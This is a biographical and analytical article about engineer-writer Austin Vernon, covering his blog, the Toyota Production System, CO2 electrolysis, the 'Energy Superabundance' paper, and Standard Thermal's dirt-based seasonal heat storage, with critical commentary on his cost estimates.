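# Austin Vernon, engineer and writer on energy and industry

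## Vernon's career and the start of the blog, to 2021

Austin Vernon is an American chemical engineer who writes about energy, manufacturing, defence and software on a blog he started in 2021. He co-wrote the 2022 paper "Energy Superabundance" with the economist Eli Dourado, and he leads Standard Thermal, a company that stores solar energy as heat in piles of dirt. In a typical post, he takes an industry that seems stuck or a technology that excites people, works out what each part costs, and asks which of those costs anyone could remove. Vernon (2021) describes his readership as small but heavily technical in *FAQ*, a page he has since updated.

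Most of what is public about Vernon's working life comes from a brief account he gave Dwarkesh Patel in *Austin Vernon*, a September 2022 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He has a degree in chemical engineering, worked as an engineer at a large processing plant, did a good deal of petroleum engineering, and taught himself to program. He loved the plant and would walk around it just to look. But it ran 99.7% of the time, with only about 26 hours of downtime a year, and people there earned their bonuses by pushing that figure towards 100%. Any proposal to change something "terrified everyone", and he decided that working there was a poor fit for him.

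The dates are approximate. In the interview he said he left, presumably meaning the plant, "five years ago or something", so around 2017. He then wrote software until late 2021, when he took up CO2 electrolysis, which uses electricity, water and a catalyst to turn carbon dioxide into fuels or chemicals. One of his software products, a data service for the oil and gas industry, had paying customers in 2022 but was still small.

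Vernon has not publicly named his university or employer, or said when he graduated. The institutions that publish him give few other details. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Austin Vernon*, his biography as a visiting senior fellow at the research centre, describes him as an engineer and writer who works on CO2 reactions. The Institute for Progress' *Austin Vernon*, his author page at a think tank that published his report in October 2022, gives much the same two-line description. Patrick McKenzie introduced him as a petroleum engineer in *The mad science of drilling the earth with Austin Vernon*, a podcast episode about fracking.

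Vernon prefers to be little known. When Patel asked on Twitter what to ask him, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested "Why so shady?" Vernon answered that fame "just doesn't seem necessary" and that he wanted his ideas to be well known but cared less about being famous himself. He also remembered, and found hilarious, a tweet in which Berger admitted he had no idea who Vernon was or whether he was credible, but found the work interesting. In his FAQ, Vernon responds to the complaint that a search for his name turns up only a baseball player by saying that he gave up baseball in middle school.

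Berger's doubt was reasonable, and readers have to judge each post separately. Vernon writes from experience about chemical plants and drilling, but he relies on reading for other subjects and tends to admit it. He told Patel that he had learned about Taiwan's defences by looking at Wikipedia "and stuff", and that he was not a full-time military analyst.

### The Toyota Production System

Vernon says he especially loves engineering, software, economics, investing and the Toyota Production System. The system runs factories with small standardised steps, an even pace and little inventory, so that defects show up quickly. In *How to Build a Giant Carmaker*, Vernon (2021) traced part of it to W. Edwards Deming, an American management thinker whom American industry ignored until Toyota used his ideas to beat Detroit's carmakers.

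The system addresses the sheer number of things that can go wrong in building a car. Vernon counts about 30,000 parts and 70,000 processes in a Toyota Camry, or 100,000 chances for a defect. The survey firm J.D. Power has found as few as 70 defects per 100 Camrys, which is one in roughly 143,000 chances. Vernon rounds this to 150,000. J.D. Power counts problems that owners report, so the rate before the factory's own repairs must be higher. Margins in the industry are thin, and one missing part can stop a whole production line.

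Inspecting finished cars is an expensive way to reach that level, because by then somebody has to repair or scrap the defective work. Deming advised changing the process until it stops producing the defect, and treating the defect as a fault of the process, never of the worker who reports it. Toyota made this routine. Engineers and workers divide assembly into small jobs that all take the same time, and agree on one way to do each. If a job takes longer than its slot, they split it again. A station starts work only when it receives a card, called a kanban, showing that the process needs its part.

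Low inventory makes mistakes visible sooner. If a station drills a hole in the wrong place and there is a week's stock between it and the next station, the factory will have made a week's worth of bad parts before anyone notices. With only two parts in between, someone notices within minutes. Vernon also treats inventory as a test of management. People who cut stock without understanding their process run out of parts and stop the line, so a plant that runs smoothly on very little stock probably has managers who understand the process.

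He is at least as interested in the cards as a way of reducing talk. A worker can see from a card what to make and when, so nobody has to discuss it. A related technique, called poka-yoke in Japanese, is to design a task so that a person cannot get it wrong. Vernon cited to Patel a paper by the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson, who tracked defects in a car factory. In his summary, once the line was running, the defect rate stayed the same whoever was working on it, because the knowledge was built into the line. But he also pointed out that many of the ideas for standardising a job come from the people who do it every day. They will keep those ideas to themselves if higher productivity could put them out of work, so companies that adopt the system nearly always promise not to lay anyone off.

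The mistake Vernon warns about most is local optimisation, which means improving one step at the expense of the whole. Patel recalled an example from the blog. At one plant, a steel part needed only seconds of treatment, but a manager had found it cheaper to ship the parts elsewhere for the next stage, and that took weeks. The parts were being worked on for only about 0.1% of their time in the system.

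Vernon argues that robots are costly and inflexible, and can lead engineers to automate a step that should not exist. His favourite example is Tesla, which built a machine to place fibreglass mats on top of its battery packs. The machine often failed to pick up the mats or misplaced them, and the line kept stopping. Eventually Elon Musk asked what the mats were for. Tesla tested a car with and without them, found no difference in cabin noise, and no longer needed the mats or the robot. In 2018, when its highly automated assembly line stalled, the company set up a second line in a tent in three weeks, using discarded conveyor belts and few robots. Vernon reports that the tent soon matched the main line in labour hours and defects per car.

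From there he argued that Tesla had gone beyond Toyota, because Toyota improves existing methods a little at a time while Tesla invents new ones, such as an aluminium alloy that let it cast large sections of the car body in one piece. He called this METAL manufacturing, a name he later told Patel he had made up because it sounded funny. This half of the essay needs more caution than the first. Vernon wrote that Tesla had cut the cost of its parts inventory by 90%, but the executive he quoted was talking about the cost of warehousing parts, which can fall for other reasons. He also compared Tesla's 43 days of inventory with 75 for Toyota and its dealers, but conceded that Tesla bunches its deliveries at the end of each quarter and that the figure might not be typical. He disclosed that he had owned Tesla shares since 2014, and said he had bought them to justify the hours he spent reading the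 company's filings.

### How the blog began

Vernon started the blog as a way to learn. He wanted to read the Bitcoin white paper, which set out how the currency works, and to understand IPFS, a peer-to-peer way of hosting files. He kept hearing that people should write, so he wrote about these subjects on a site that ran on IPFS. The site's FAQ is dated 29 May 2021. Two posts on IPFS followed on 1 June, then four on hash functions and public-key cryptography, and one on how to value a cryptocurrency.

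In *What is IPFS?*, Vernon contrasted the system with the ordinary web. A normal web address gives a file's location, such as a folder on a particular computer, while IPFS finds a file by its content. A hash function turns each file into a unique string of characters, and the computers in the network, called nodes, keep a shared directory of those strings. Any number of nodes can hold a copy of a file, so a censor has no single machine to block.

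In practice the blog kept going offline. Other nodes had no reason to store Vernon's posts, so he had to rent a cloud server and keep his own node running on it. Changing even a comma in a post also changed its hash, and the name that readers typed then had to point to the new one. Vernon had registered that name on the Ethereum blockchain, where each update cost about $50 in fees at the time. He was unwilling to pay that to publish a post or fix a typo.

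He tried a workaround called IPNS, which gives a changing site one permanent name. Cloudflare, which connected ordinary browsers to the site, then had to find his server through that name, but could not always do so. He gave up and moved to Fleek, a commercial hosting service that goes straight to the content hash, and added a conventional domain name, which costs almost nothing to redirect. The FAQ's advice to readers considering IPFS for their own sites is "Probably not."

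In his eighth post, "So, You Want to Build a House More Efficiently", published on 25 June 2021, Vernon turned to a different subject and asked why construction has not become cheaper in the way that cars and computer chips have. He put much of the blame on transport. A box of insulation costs about as much to ship as a box of chips, but shipping is a negligible part of the chips' price. A Camry is worth roughly seven times as much per cubic foot as a house. Chip makers can therefore serve the world from a few giant plants, where talented people refine every step, while a factory for house sections can sell only within a few hundred miles and fails when the local market declines. Buyers add to the problem by wanting their houses to look different from the neighbours'. Vernon noted that even Toyota had tried prefabricated housing without winning a significant share of the market.

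Almost every successful advance in house building that Vernon could find was small enough for one person to carry: the two-by-four, the nail gun, the sheet of drywall, the roll of plastic pipe. He proposed more advances of this kind, beginning with lumber that a machine cuts to the architect's drawings and stamps with instructions. He thought his whole list might save 20% to 30%, and he expected buyers to spend the savings on fancier countertops. His cost figures came from Brian Potter's blog *Construction Physics*. He also thanked Eli Dourado, his future co-author, for "many tech conversations", so the two knew each other by then.

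The post reached Hacker News, a link-sharing forum popular with programmers, and Vernon concluded that people might want to read more like it. He told Patel that without that early attention he would have blogged far less, and wondered how many people had given up after three posts when a fourth might have found readers. He earned nothing from the writing in 2022, but said that what he had learned and the few people he had met could be worth far more than a fee. He began accepting job advertisements in June 2023.

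### The archive to July 2026

By 10 July 2026 Vernon had published 74 posts on the site, not counting the FAQ. The table below groups them roughly by title, though several could fit in more than one row.

| Subject | Posts | Typical topics |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and carbon | 35 | geothermal drilling, solar, nuclear, power grids, carbon capture |
| Defence | 11 | guided bombs, naval shipbuilding, drones |
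| Manufacturing, construction and business | 10 | carmaking, house building, Standard Oil |
| Transport | 7 | tunnels, electric trucks, battery-powered ships |
| Cryptography and IPFS | 7 | hash functions, public keys |
| Software and AI | 4 | productivity, AI agents in companies |

Vernon wrote all seven of his posts on cryptography and IPFS in the blog's first month. He has written about geothermal energy over the longest period, with seven posts from July 2021 to February 2026. He began writing about defence in March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with a post on Russia's shortage of guided bombs. The row for software and AI is short, but it includes the August 2021 post on why software does not show up in productivity figures. He told Patel that he had "caught lightning in a bottle" with that post.

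Vernon wrote 24 posts in 2021, 16 in each of the next two years, and five in 2024. In August 2025 he mentioned that he had been working on a startup for two years, which may well explain the drop. He also copies posts to the newsletter service Substack, which has an October 2023 piece on Ukraine's arsenal that is missing from the main site.

### Kilowatts, kilowatt-hours and prices

Nearly half of this writing concerns energy, and much of it depends on the difference between two units that are easy to confuse. A kilowatt is a rate of energy flow, and a kilowatt-hour is the energy delivered at that rate in one hour. A two-kilowatt heater that runs for half an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. Batteries are rated in both units, since a battery's kilowatts limit how fast it can deliver energy and its kilowatt-hours limit how much it can hold.

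Engineers measure power plants in megawatts and megawatt-hours, which are a thousand times larger than kilowatts and kilowatt-hours. A one-megawatt plant that never stopped would produce 8,760 megawatt-hours in a year, but real plants do stop. Vernon told Patel that American nuclear reactors ran about 60% of the time around 1980. By 2022 they ran more than 90% of the time, so the same megawatts yielded about 50% more megawatt-hours. He compared this to "buy two, get one free" and thought it was a large part of why utilities stopped ordering new reactors.

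Wholesale electricity sells by the megawatt-hour, and $10 per megawatt-hour is one cent per kilowatt-hour. Households pay several times the wholesale price because their bills also cover the wires and the utility's other costs. In the 2022 interview, Vernon put solar power at around $25 per megawatt-hour, perhaps a little more, and the usual wholesale price in Texas at $25 to $30. He guessed $40 to $50 at best for the newest reactor designs, and possibly $80. He hoped solar would reach $10. He gave these estimates in conversation, but the gaps between them are wide enough to support his argument.

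A thermal kilowatt-hour is a kilowatt-hour of heat, and a power plant can turn only part of it back into electricity. Plants usually do this by boiling water to drive a steam turbine. Vernon has little hope for any new power source that depends on a steam turbine, including fusion. Turbines are a mature technology whose cost can hardly fall further, and he told Patel that the turbine, the condenser and the equipment around them cost enough to make a plant uncompetitive in most deregulated power markets.

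## Fuels from carbon dioxide and the energy superabundance paper, 2021 to 2023

Airlines and plastics factories can make little use of cheap solar power unless someone can turn it into fuel or raw materials. Vernon began working on this conversion in late 2021. He told Patel that he got the idea from writing his "heating fuel post", which had led him to a startup called Prometheus Fuels. He then talked to Brian Heligman, who told him to do it, "but not what Prometheus is doing".

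Vernon did not give the post's title, but he almost certainly meant *Electrify Everything is Slow* (Vernon, 2021), published on 7 September 2021. In it he argued against trying to heat every building with electricity and described Prometheus's process in detail. A heat pump moves heat from the outside air into a house, and in mild weather it can deliver four units of heat for each unit of electricity. The ratio falls as the air gets colder, which is also when people need the most heat. A grid must be able to meet peak demand, so a cold region with only electric heating would have to pay for power plants and lines that sat idle for most of the year. Batteries would not help much, since a battery kept for rare cold snaps might charge and discharge only a few times a year.

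Vernon preferred a fuel that people could burn in their existing furnaces. Prometheus wanted to use electricity to make such a fuel, called an electrofuel, from air. In the process he described, salty water absorbs CO2 from the air, and an electric current and a copper-and-carbon catalyst turn the CO2 into alcohols such as ethanol. A filter of carbon nanotubes separates the alcohol from the water with 90% less energy than distillation. A second catalyst converts the alcohol into the ingredients of jet fuel, which is similar to heating oil.

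Vernon reported that Prometheus hoped to have competitive fuel within two years, which now looks optimistic. More than four years later, in January 2026, Prometheus Fuels (2026) announced that two independent engineering reviews had confirmed a demonstration of its new process for making kerosene in commercial-scale cells.

The idea also appealed to Vernon personally because he had always wanted his own chemical plant. Plants cost billions of dollars, but he thought the new technology might, for a time, let someone start with a small one.

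### How the cell works

The device is called an electrolyser. It has two electrodes, an anode and a cathode, and a power supply that pulls electrons from the first and pushes them to the second. At the anode, water comes apart into oxygen, hydrogen ions and electrons. The ions cross to the cathode, where a catalyst helps them combine with CO2 and the incoming electrons to make a more complex molecule. For ethylene, the raw material of the most common plastic, the two halves of the reaction are:

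- Anode: 6 H2O → 3 O2 + 12 H+ + 12 electrons
- Cathode: 2 CO2 + 12 H+ + 12 electrons → C2H4 + 4 H2O

The ions and electrons cancel, so overall two molecules of CO2 and two of water become one of ethylene and three of oxygen. Other reactions can yield carbon monoxide, formic acid, methane or ethanol, and some of the electricity always goes into side reactions. Vernon did not tell Patel which product he had chosen, and said it was not yet clear which products would suit which approach.

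The electrodes have to be very close together ("smushed together", as Vernon put it) because electrical resistance between them wastes energy. Even a millimetre-scale gap wastes a lot of electricity, according to *Ethylene production from CO2 and water co-electrolysis*, an article on cells of this type.

Patel introduced the project as a new method for carbon capture, which is misleading. The cell uses CO2 but does not collect it. Another process has to capture it from the air or from a source such as an ethanol plant. If the product is a fuel, burning it releases the CO2 back into the air.

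Vernon could work on this in his garage because an electrolyser is a flat plate. Ordinary chemical plants carry out reactions inside vessels, and large vessels cost less per litre of capacity. Doubling every dimension of a tank increases its volume eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so each litre needs about half as much steel if the walls stay equally thick. Chemical companies therefore build very large plants. In an electrolyser the reaction happens on the surface of the plate, so doubling the area roughly doubles both the output and the material, and small electrolysers have much less of a cost disadvantage.

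It also means a small cell is a fair guide to a large one. Vernon's had an area of 100 square centimetres, about the size of a drinks coaster, and he expected a bigger version to behave similarly as long as the fluids still mixed well. Many laboratory cells at the time were smaller than a postage stamp and very hard to make, so he also wanted to find out whether his could be manufactured. University researchers have since built larger cells. Chemical Processing's *Tandem Electrochemical Process Transforms CO2 into Acetate and Ethylene* (2024) describes a pair of linked cells at Washington University in St. Louis, of 500 and 1,000 square centimetres, that ran for more than 125 hours on about 1.1 kilowatts.

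### The price of electricity and the rival route

Vernon expected products from electrolysers to start competing with fossil ones when electricity fell to between $10 and $20 per megawatt-hour, depending on the product and the method. He estimated around $15 for ethanol, ethylene and methanol. Solar power then cost about $25, so he thought the idea was "not science fiction". If it worked, he said, the cost of making fuel this way would cap the price of oil.

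Electricity and equipment are the largest costs of making carbon monoxide in a low-temperature electrolyser today, according to *Carbon Monoxide*, a cost summary from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). Electricity is cheapest when the sun is shining, but a company that runs its electrolyser only in those hours has to recover the whole cost of the equipment from a fraction of the output. Vernon argued in 2021 that cells working in water at mild temperatures and pressures could be cheap enough to leave idle the rest of the time. Much of his case depended on that low cost, which was still a hope.

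Vernon told Patel he really liked the approach of Terraform Industries, which had chosen a safer route. The company uses an electrolyser only to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. It captures CO2 separately, then reacts it with the hydrogen to make methane, the main component of natural gas. Industry already does each step on a large scale, and ammonia plants have long used the methane reaction. Terraform was aiming for electricity at $10 per megawatt-hour, the bottom of Vernon's range, because its process is simple but somewhat inefficient and methane sells for less per tonne than the alternatives.

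Vernon wanted the electrolyser to do more of the chemistry, which would eliminate other equipment and make small plants practical. But he placed himself "on the speculative edge" and guessed that the world's CO2 electrolysers together made only kilograms a day of products that industry makes by the millions of tonnes. Terraform (2025) reported that its more conservative route had produced pipeline-grade gas from sunlight and air in 2024, and that it had added methanol to its plans.

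When Patel suggested that success could mean a trillion-dollar company, Vernon was doubtful. Fuels and plastics are commodities, and transport costs would force him to build plants around the world, where somebody would eventually work out his methods. He expected a few early competitors to keep growing and hold down each other's margins.

In September 2022 Vernon was the only person working on the project full-time. He had done rough design calculations and was trying to meet targets for reliability, energy use and the concentration of the product. No public account of how the project ended has come to light, and none of the post titles on his blog refers to the project. Vernon says he has led Standard Thermal since about 2023, so he had probably put the electrolyser aside by then. His undated biographies at the Center for Growth and Opportunity and the Institute for Progress still describe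 the work as current.

A possible clue is Vernon's March 2025 post about startups that sell commodities such as hydrocarbons and plastics, in which he argued that making the business financially viable matters more than creating the product.

### Energy superabundance

While working on the cell, Vernon wrote a broader case for cheap energy with Eli Dourado, a senior research fellow at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity. Dourado had written about transport regulation, including a 2016 paper with Samuel Hammond on how to bring back supersonic flight. Dourado later joined the board of Vernon's company.

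The centre published their policy paper, *Energy Superabundance* (Vernon and Dourado, 2022), in June 2022. In it, they complained that industry and government had spent decades trying to use less energy and had hardly thought about what people could do with more. They used "energy superabundance" to mean a future in which clean energy is so cheap and plentiful that nobody has a reason to limit how much they use. Their working definition was 40 kilowatts per person, which they admitted was somewhat arbitrary. That equals each person running 20 two-kilowatt heaters day and night, although the figure covers all the energy that goes into transport, industry and power plants.

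| Place and year | Kilowatts per person |
|---|---|
| World, 2019 | 2.4 |
| United States, 2019 | 9.2 |
| United States, 1979 | 10.8 |
| Iceland, 2019 | 20.5 |
| Superabundance | 40 |

For everyone alive in 2019 to reach 40 kilowatts, the world would have needed about 17 times as much energy as it used.

Energy would also have to become extremely cheap. Vernon and Dourado cited a long-run price elasticity of −0.572, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises consumption by about 0.57%. If that held at any scale, doubling the supply would lower the price by 70%, and Americans would go from using 9.2 kilowatts each to 40 only if the price fell by about 92%. Rising incomes would also increase consumption, and Vernon and Dourado called their own use of the elasticity naive, but the estimate gives a rough idea of how far away the goal is.

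Most of the paper describes what people might do with the energy. In freight, Vernon and Dourado estimated that electric motors and automation together could cut the cost of trucking by nearly 60% per mile. Goods would then move from trains to trucks, which use more energy but leave when the customer wants. They expected air freight to respond even more strongly and suggested that halving its price might triple demand. That figure depends heavily on how they applied an estimated elasticity of −5.6. If they had applied it the same way they did for energy, they would have predicted a nearly fiftyfold rise in demand.

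For passenger travel, they relied on Marchetti's constant, the finding that people in very different societies spend a little over an hour a day travelling. If it holds, people use faster transport to travel farther instead of saving time. Their most extreme case was a flight from Los Angeles to Sydney on SpaceX's Starship rocket, which they estimated would take 40,000 megawatt-hours, compared with 2,000 for a Boeing 747. The comparison seems uneven because the rocket's figure includes the energy needed to make its fuel synthetically and the 747's does not. The ratio is closer to nine than to twenty if only the energy in the fuel is counted.

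Their water estimates are more modest. Desalination takes about 10 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 gallons, roughly four times as much as treating and distributing river or lake water. Condensing water from the air takes 70 times as much as desalination, so they expected it to remain niche.

Farming under artificial light could use enormous amounts of energy. Growing a kilogram of rice indoors might take 150 kilowatt-hours, and one analysis put wheat at almost 400. Vernon and Dourado doubted that staple crops could compete at those levels. They supposed that breeders and engineers could get both down to 30. Growing all the world's wheat and rice indoors would then take twice the electricity the world produced at the time. Even at two cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each kilogram would cost 60 cents, more than wheat usually sells for. They expected indoor farming to cost more than field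 farming for decades, and perhaps always.

They made no estimate for computing, which Vernon told Patel would run short of chips before energy.

### Does growth need more energy?

Vernon and Dourado wanted abundant energy because they thought it would make economies grow faster. Rich countries use more energy because they can afford it, but the two argued that using more energy also makes countries richer, citing a 2011 study by Ansgar Belke, Frauke Dobnik and Christian Dreger. Studies of this kind examine how energy use and output move together over time, and it is hard to rule out a third cause that drives both. One such study is weak support for a claim so important to the paper.

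Patel objected that American energy use per person had risen by about 2% a year until the 1970s and then stopped rising, while the economy continued to grow. By the paper's own figures, the average American used about 15% less energy in 2019 than in 1979. Vernon and Dourado noted that the decline roughly coincides with what the economist Tyler Cowen calls the Great Stagnation, a long period of slower growth. But the economy still grew during that period, and the timing does not show whether lower energy use slowed growth or the reverse.

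Vernon replied that efficiency has diminishing returns. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy for a task, and each further saving takes more effort as engineers approach that minimum. He thought people were the scarcest resource, and that cheap energy would free them from having to find ways to do without it. When Patel asked him to imagine that computer chips had stopped improving in 2005, Vernon said engineers would all be optimising old products instead of building new ones.

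It is reasonable to argue that growth through efficiency must eventually slow, but the argument doesn't establish how soon, and it doesn't account for the last fifty years. Vernon's case was stronger for poor countries, many of which lack coal, gas or reliable grids and could install solar panels without waiting for any of them. He told Patel to think of rich countries doubling their energy use and Africa increasing its use tenfold. Doubling would still leave Americans well short of the paper's 40 kilowatts.

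The paper said red tape stood in the way, including at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. Three months later, Vernon seemed to take a different view, telling Patel that people oversold regulation as the reason for nuclear power's troubles and that the commission was in some ways a success story.

### The carbon shortage

Vernon and Dourado thought that if electricity regularly cost less than $20 per megawatt-hour, companies could use electrolysers to make ethylene from air and water at competitive prices. Each tonne of plastic made from it would take up 3.14 tonnes of CO2, because two molecules of CO2, weighing 88 atomic mass units, yield one molecule of ethylene weighing 28. Landfills would hold the carbon for hundreds of years after people threw the plastic away.

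They calculated that if the industry made three billion tonnes of plastic a year, several times what the world makes now, it would bury all of humanity's past emissions in 150 years, and governments might then have to tax people for taking carbon out of the air. They called a carbon shortage "inevitable" once such processes became economical, but would not say whether it would take 75 years or 750.

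Vernon was a little more cautious about the date with Patel, who reminded him of an email on Cowen's blog that predicted a shortage by the end of the century. Vernon still thought a shortage extremely likely, but said that one that early would take a lot of growth. He also pointed out that his arithmetic assumed no other carbon emissions.

"Inevitable" is too strong even if the technology works. The shortage would require people to keep burying plastic instead of burning it for a century or more after doing so had become a problem. Vernon and Dourado also suggested a remedy, joking that our great-great-grandchildren would have to start drilling for fossil fuels again to prevent global cooling.

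### Related work, 2022 and 2023

In the executive summary, the centre credits Vernon and Dourado with coining "energy superabundance". Governors of western US states have since used the phrase, but they may have come up with it independently.

Vernon continued to write about the physical limits on clean energy. In October 2022 the Institute for Progress published his report "Decarbonization Won't Require as Much Land as You Think", in which he argues that the world can reach net zero emissions without giving up hundreds of thousands of square kilometres to energy farms. A month later he and Stephen Malina wrote "The Decentralization of Atoms is Underrated", an essay praising flexible and distributed technologies. In June 2023 Vernon published a post on how to capture billions of tonnes of CO2 from the air, a step he had left to others when working on his own cell.

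## Standard Thermal and heat storage in piles of dirt, 2023 to 2026

Vernon's company, Standard Thermal, is trying to store summer solar energy for the winter by heating a very large pile of dirt, a cruder method than making fuel. When Vernon described the company in August 2025, he noted that solar arrays at high latitudes can produce five or six times as much electricity in summer as in winter. Batteries are too expensive for seasonal storage, which means holding that surplus for months.

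The idea developed from Vernon's interest in storing heat in bricks. His September 2023 article *The Case for Brick Thermal Storage* looked at startups such as Rondo Energy that heat bricks with electric wire and use them to make steam for factories. He cited an estimate of $5 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, which is cheap for a store that fills and empties every day. A seasonal store earns money from only one or two cycles a year, and he thought it would have to cost less than $1 per kilowatt-hour to compete with natural gas.

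That ruled out bricks, so he turned to a proposal by Charles Forsberg, a nuclear engineer at MIT, for a heap of crushed granite in a metal building, with oil or molten salt to carry the heat. Forsberg's heap would discharge in 30 hours and might cost $2 to $4 per kilowatt-hour. Vernon reasoned that a seasonal heap could discharge over weeks or months. Air could then replace the salt, boulders could replace the small stones, and the building could be left out. He guessed that this might bring the cost down to between $0.30 and $0.50 per kilowatt-hour. The heap would still be huge, since running a 500-megawatt coal plant for 120 days would take 500 acres of rock stacked 20 metres high. He conceded that there was no market for such systems yet.

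By 2025 he had replaced the granite with whatever dirt was already on the site. He was aiming for less than $0.10 per thermal kilowatt-hour, comparable to the cost of storing natural gas in depleted gas fields.

### How the pile works

Solar panels surround the mound and send their electricity straight to heating elements buried in it, with no connection to the grid. The elements heat the dirt to 600 °C or more. Fluid in pipes running through the mound carries heat to a factory, a town's heating network or a power plant's steam system. The outer layer of dirt insulates the rest. Large mounds lose a smaller share of their heat than small ones because they have less surface area relative to their volume.

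Dirt conducts heat poorly, which helps keep heat in but makes it hard to extract quickly. A hot block tens of metres across can take years to cool, but in minutes or hours a pipe can draw heat only from the few centimetres around it. Steel mills heat and cool their storage bricks about 25 times a day, so the bricks need a honeycomb shape with a large surface area. A dirt mound heated and cooled that often would need pipes and heaters almost everywhere.

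Vernon avoids the problem by choosing customers who draw heat slowly. Most factories that use heat run steadily, and he cites models in which a typical American site needs 1,500 megawatt-hours of storage for each megawatt of output. For each megawatt, the site would draw 24 megawatt-hours a day, or 1.6% of a full store. The heat has months to reach the pipes, so they can be far apart. Slow operation also does less damage to the material, since repeated heating and cooling makes solids crack and crumble.

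A ton of dirt stores about 20 thermal kilowatt-hours for every 100 °C of temperature change, or 80 between 200 °C and 600 °C. Bulldozers can pile up nearby dirt for about $1 a ton, so over that range the dirt itself costs about $0.013 per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity. Refractory bricks cost about $500 a ton and store a similar amount of heat per ton at the same temperatures.

Storing 1,500 megawatt-hours of heat for one megawatt of output takes 18,750 tons of dirt, enough to fill about five Olympic swimming pools. Moving the dirt would cost less than $20,000. Vernon's target allows $150,000 for the whole store, including the heaters, the pipes and everything else inside the mound. He acknowledges that these parts are much harder to make cheap than the dirt.

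### The cost of the sunlight

Even free storage would be useless if the solar power feeding it cost too much. As his benchmark, Vernon used the investment bank Lazard's lowest 2025 estimate for a large American solar farm, $38 per megawatt-hour. That is equivalent to natural gas at more than $11 per thousand cubic feet, when gas was trading for $3 to $4.

The panels accounted for only $200 to $250 of the farm's $1,150 cost per kilowatt. Vernon asked what each of the other parts was for, much as Tesla did with its battery line. Leaving out the grid connection, with its inverters, transformers and substations, saves more than $300 per kilowatt. He also drops the motorised trackers that turn panels towards the sun. Each panel produces less electricity when it lies nearly flat, but the array needs only a third to a half of the land and half the wiring.

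He estimated that such an array would cost $300 to $350 per kilowatt in the United States. Its levelized cost, the average cost per unit of energy over the plant's life, including construction and financing, could be as low as $16 per megawatt-hour, equivalent to gas at $4.70 per million Btu. Most American customers pay one and a half to three times the trading price of gas to cover transport, storage and distribution, so the array could compete with gas.

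The $16 per megawatt-hour does not include storage. Under Vernon's 2023 assumptions of a 5% discount rate, a thirty-year life and one cycle a year, storage at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour of capacity adds about $6.50 per megawatt-hour of heat stored. Heat saved from summer would then cost around $22.50 per megawatt-hour before any losses, equivalent to gas at $6.60 per million Btu. At that price, it would suit a farm that burns propane but not an ammonia plant beside a gas field.

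### A thousand times cheaper than batteries

Vernon describes the storage in his summary as "1000x cheaper than batteries". The figure comes from dividing $100 per kilowatt-hour, a good price for installed batteries, by his $0.10 for dirt storage. Dirt stores heat rather than electricity, which makes no difference to a customer who wants heat. For a customer who wants electricity, Vernon expects to recover only 40% to 45% of the energy, so each kilowatt-hour of electricity needs $0.22 to $0.25 worth of storage, and the ratio falls to between 400 and 450.

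Neither price includes solar panels, and the dirt system needs more of them because it loses more energy. It takes in 2.2 to 2.5 kilowatt-hours for each one it returns as electricity, while a battery takes in little more than one. The panels also account for most of the cost. If they average a fifth of their rated power, one megawatt of steady heat requires about five megawatts of panels, which cost roughly $1.6 million at Vernon's prices, more than ten times as much as the storage.

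Batteries already cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour to install in much of the world, but the $0.10 price is a target, which Vernon expects to reach in later systems, especially those above a few megawatts.

Even so, a seasonal store has to be hundreds of times cheaper than a battery to be worth building. On the same financial terms, a battery costing $100 per kilowatt-hour would add $6,500 to the cost of each megawatt-hour if it cycled once a year, but about $18 if it cycled every day, ignoring wear. Vernon, who calls himself an extreme battery optimist, leaves daily storage to batteries.

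The turbine is a more serious omission for anyone who wants electricity. In 2023 Vernon thought a new one would add about 40% to the capital cost of a seasonal system. For his 500-megawatt example, which needed almost 3,000 gigawatt-hours of storage, that implies a turbine cost of $360 million to $600 million. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the storage would cost $300 million, less than the turbine.

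### Reusing coal plants

Vernon proposes reusing the turbines in old coal plants. Hot dirt would make the steam, so a plant would keep its grid connection but no longer need scrubbers to clean its exhaust. He thinks this kind of storage might eventually supply around 10% of electricity, mostly on days when solar output is poor and prices are high.

He tested part of this idea with researchers at Stanford University and the Carnegie Institution for Science. *Thermal Energy Storage in Dirt for Repowering Decommissioned Coal Plants* (Wongel, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) models the grid of the contiguous United States as a single point, with no limits on moving power between regions. For every hour of a four-year period, they looked for the cheapest mix of wind, solar, gas, oil, batteries, hydrogen storage and hot dirt.

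At the costs they assumed were current, wind supplied most of the electricity, and gas and hot dirt filled in when wind was low and demand was high. Removing gas and oil from the model roughly tripled the electricity from dirt, while removing wind and solar instead cut it to a ninth. Dirt stayed in the cheapest mix even when they allowed $500 per thermal kilowatt for a more expensive turbine refit.

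The result is encouraging for Vernon, but much of it depends on cost estimates from Orca Sciences, which was incubating Standard Thermal and which Wongel and colleagues list as Vernon's affiliation. The analysis left out the cost of the turbine and generator, which is reasonable for a plant that would otherwise close. It was also based on heating the dirt with grid electricity, while the company plans to use its own solar panels.

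One finding complicates Vernon's argument that slow heat extraction is good enough. If dirt storage became about a quarter cheaper than the estimates, the first operators to enter the market would do best by saving their heat and releasing much of it in the few hours a year when electricity costs most. They would then have to pay for fast heat extraction, which Vernon designed the system to avoid.

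### What the company had built by August 2025

Standard Thermal had a 100-kilowatt solar array and a test mound in Oklahoma. Vernon and his colleagues designed and built the array, finishing it within six months of deciding to go ahead. They tried at least half a dozen arrangements of pipes and heaters before settling on a way to build the mound. The company had three permanent employees. Jimmy Williams had joined in the summer of 2024 to work on the heaters, and Brian Pal had joined more recently to turn the prototypes into a design the company could repeat at other sites.

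The heaters were the hardest part. The resistor material costs $1 to $2 per kilowatt, but a packaged system from an existing supplier can cost hundreds, because a heating element that should last for years can burn out in a second under the wrong conditions. Vernon's target was $10 per kilowatt, or $50,000 for the five megawatts of panels in the example above. Heaters at $200 per kilowatt would cost $1 million, nearly seven times the budget for the entire store. After the company had spent ten months testing large numbers of heaters to destruction, Vernon thought the latest results pointed towards meeting the target.

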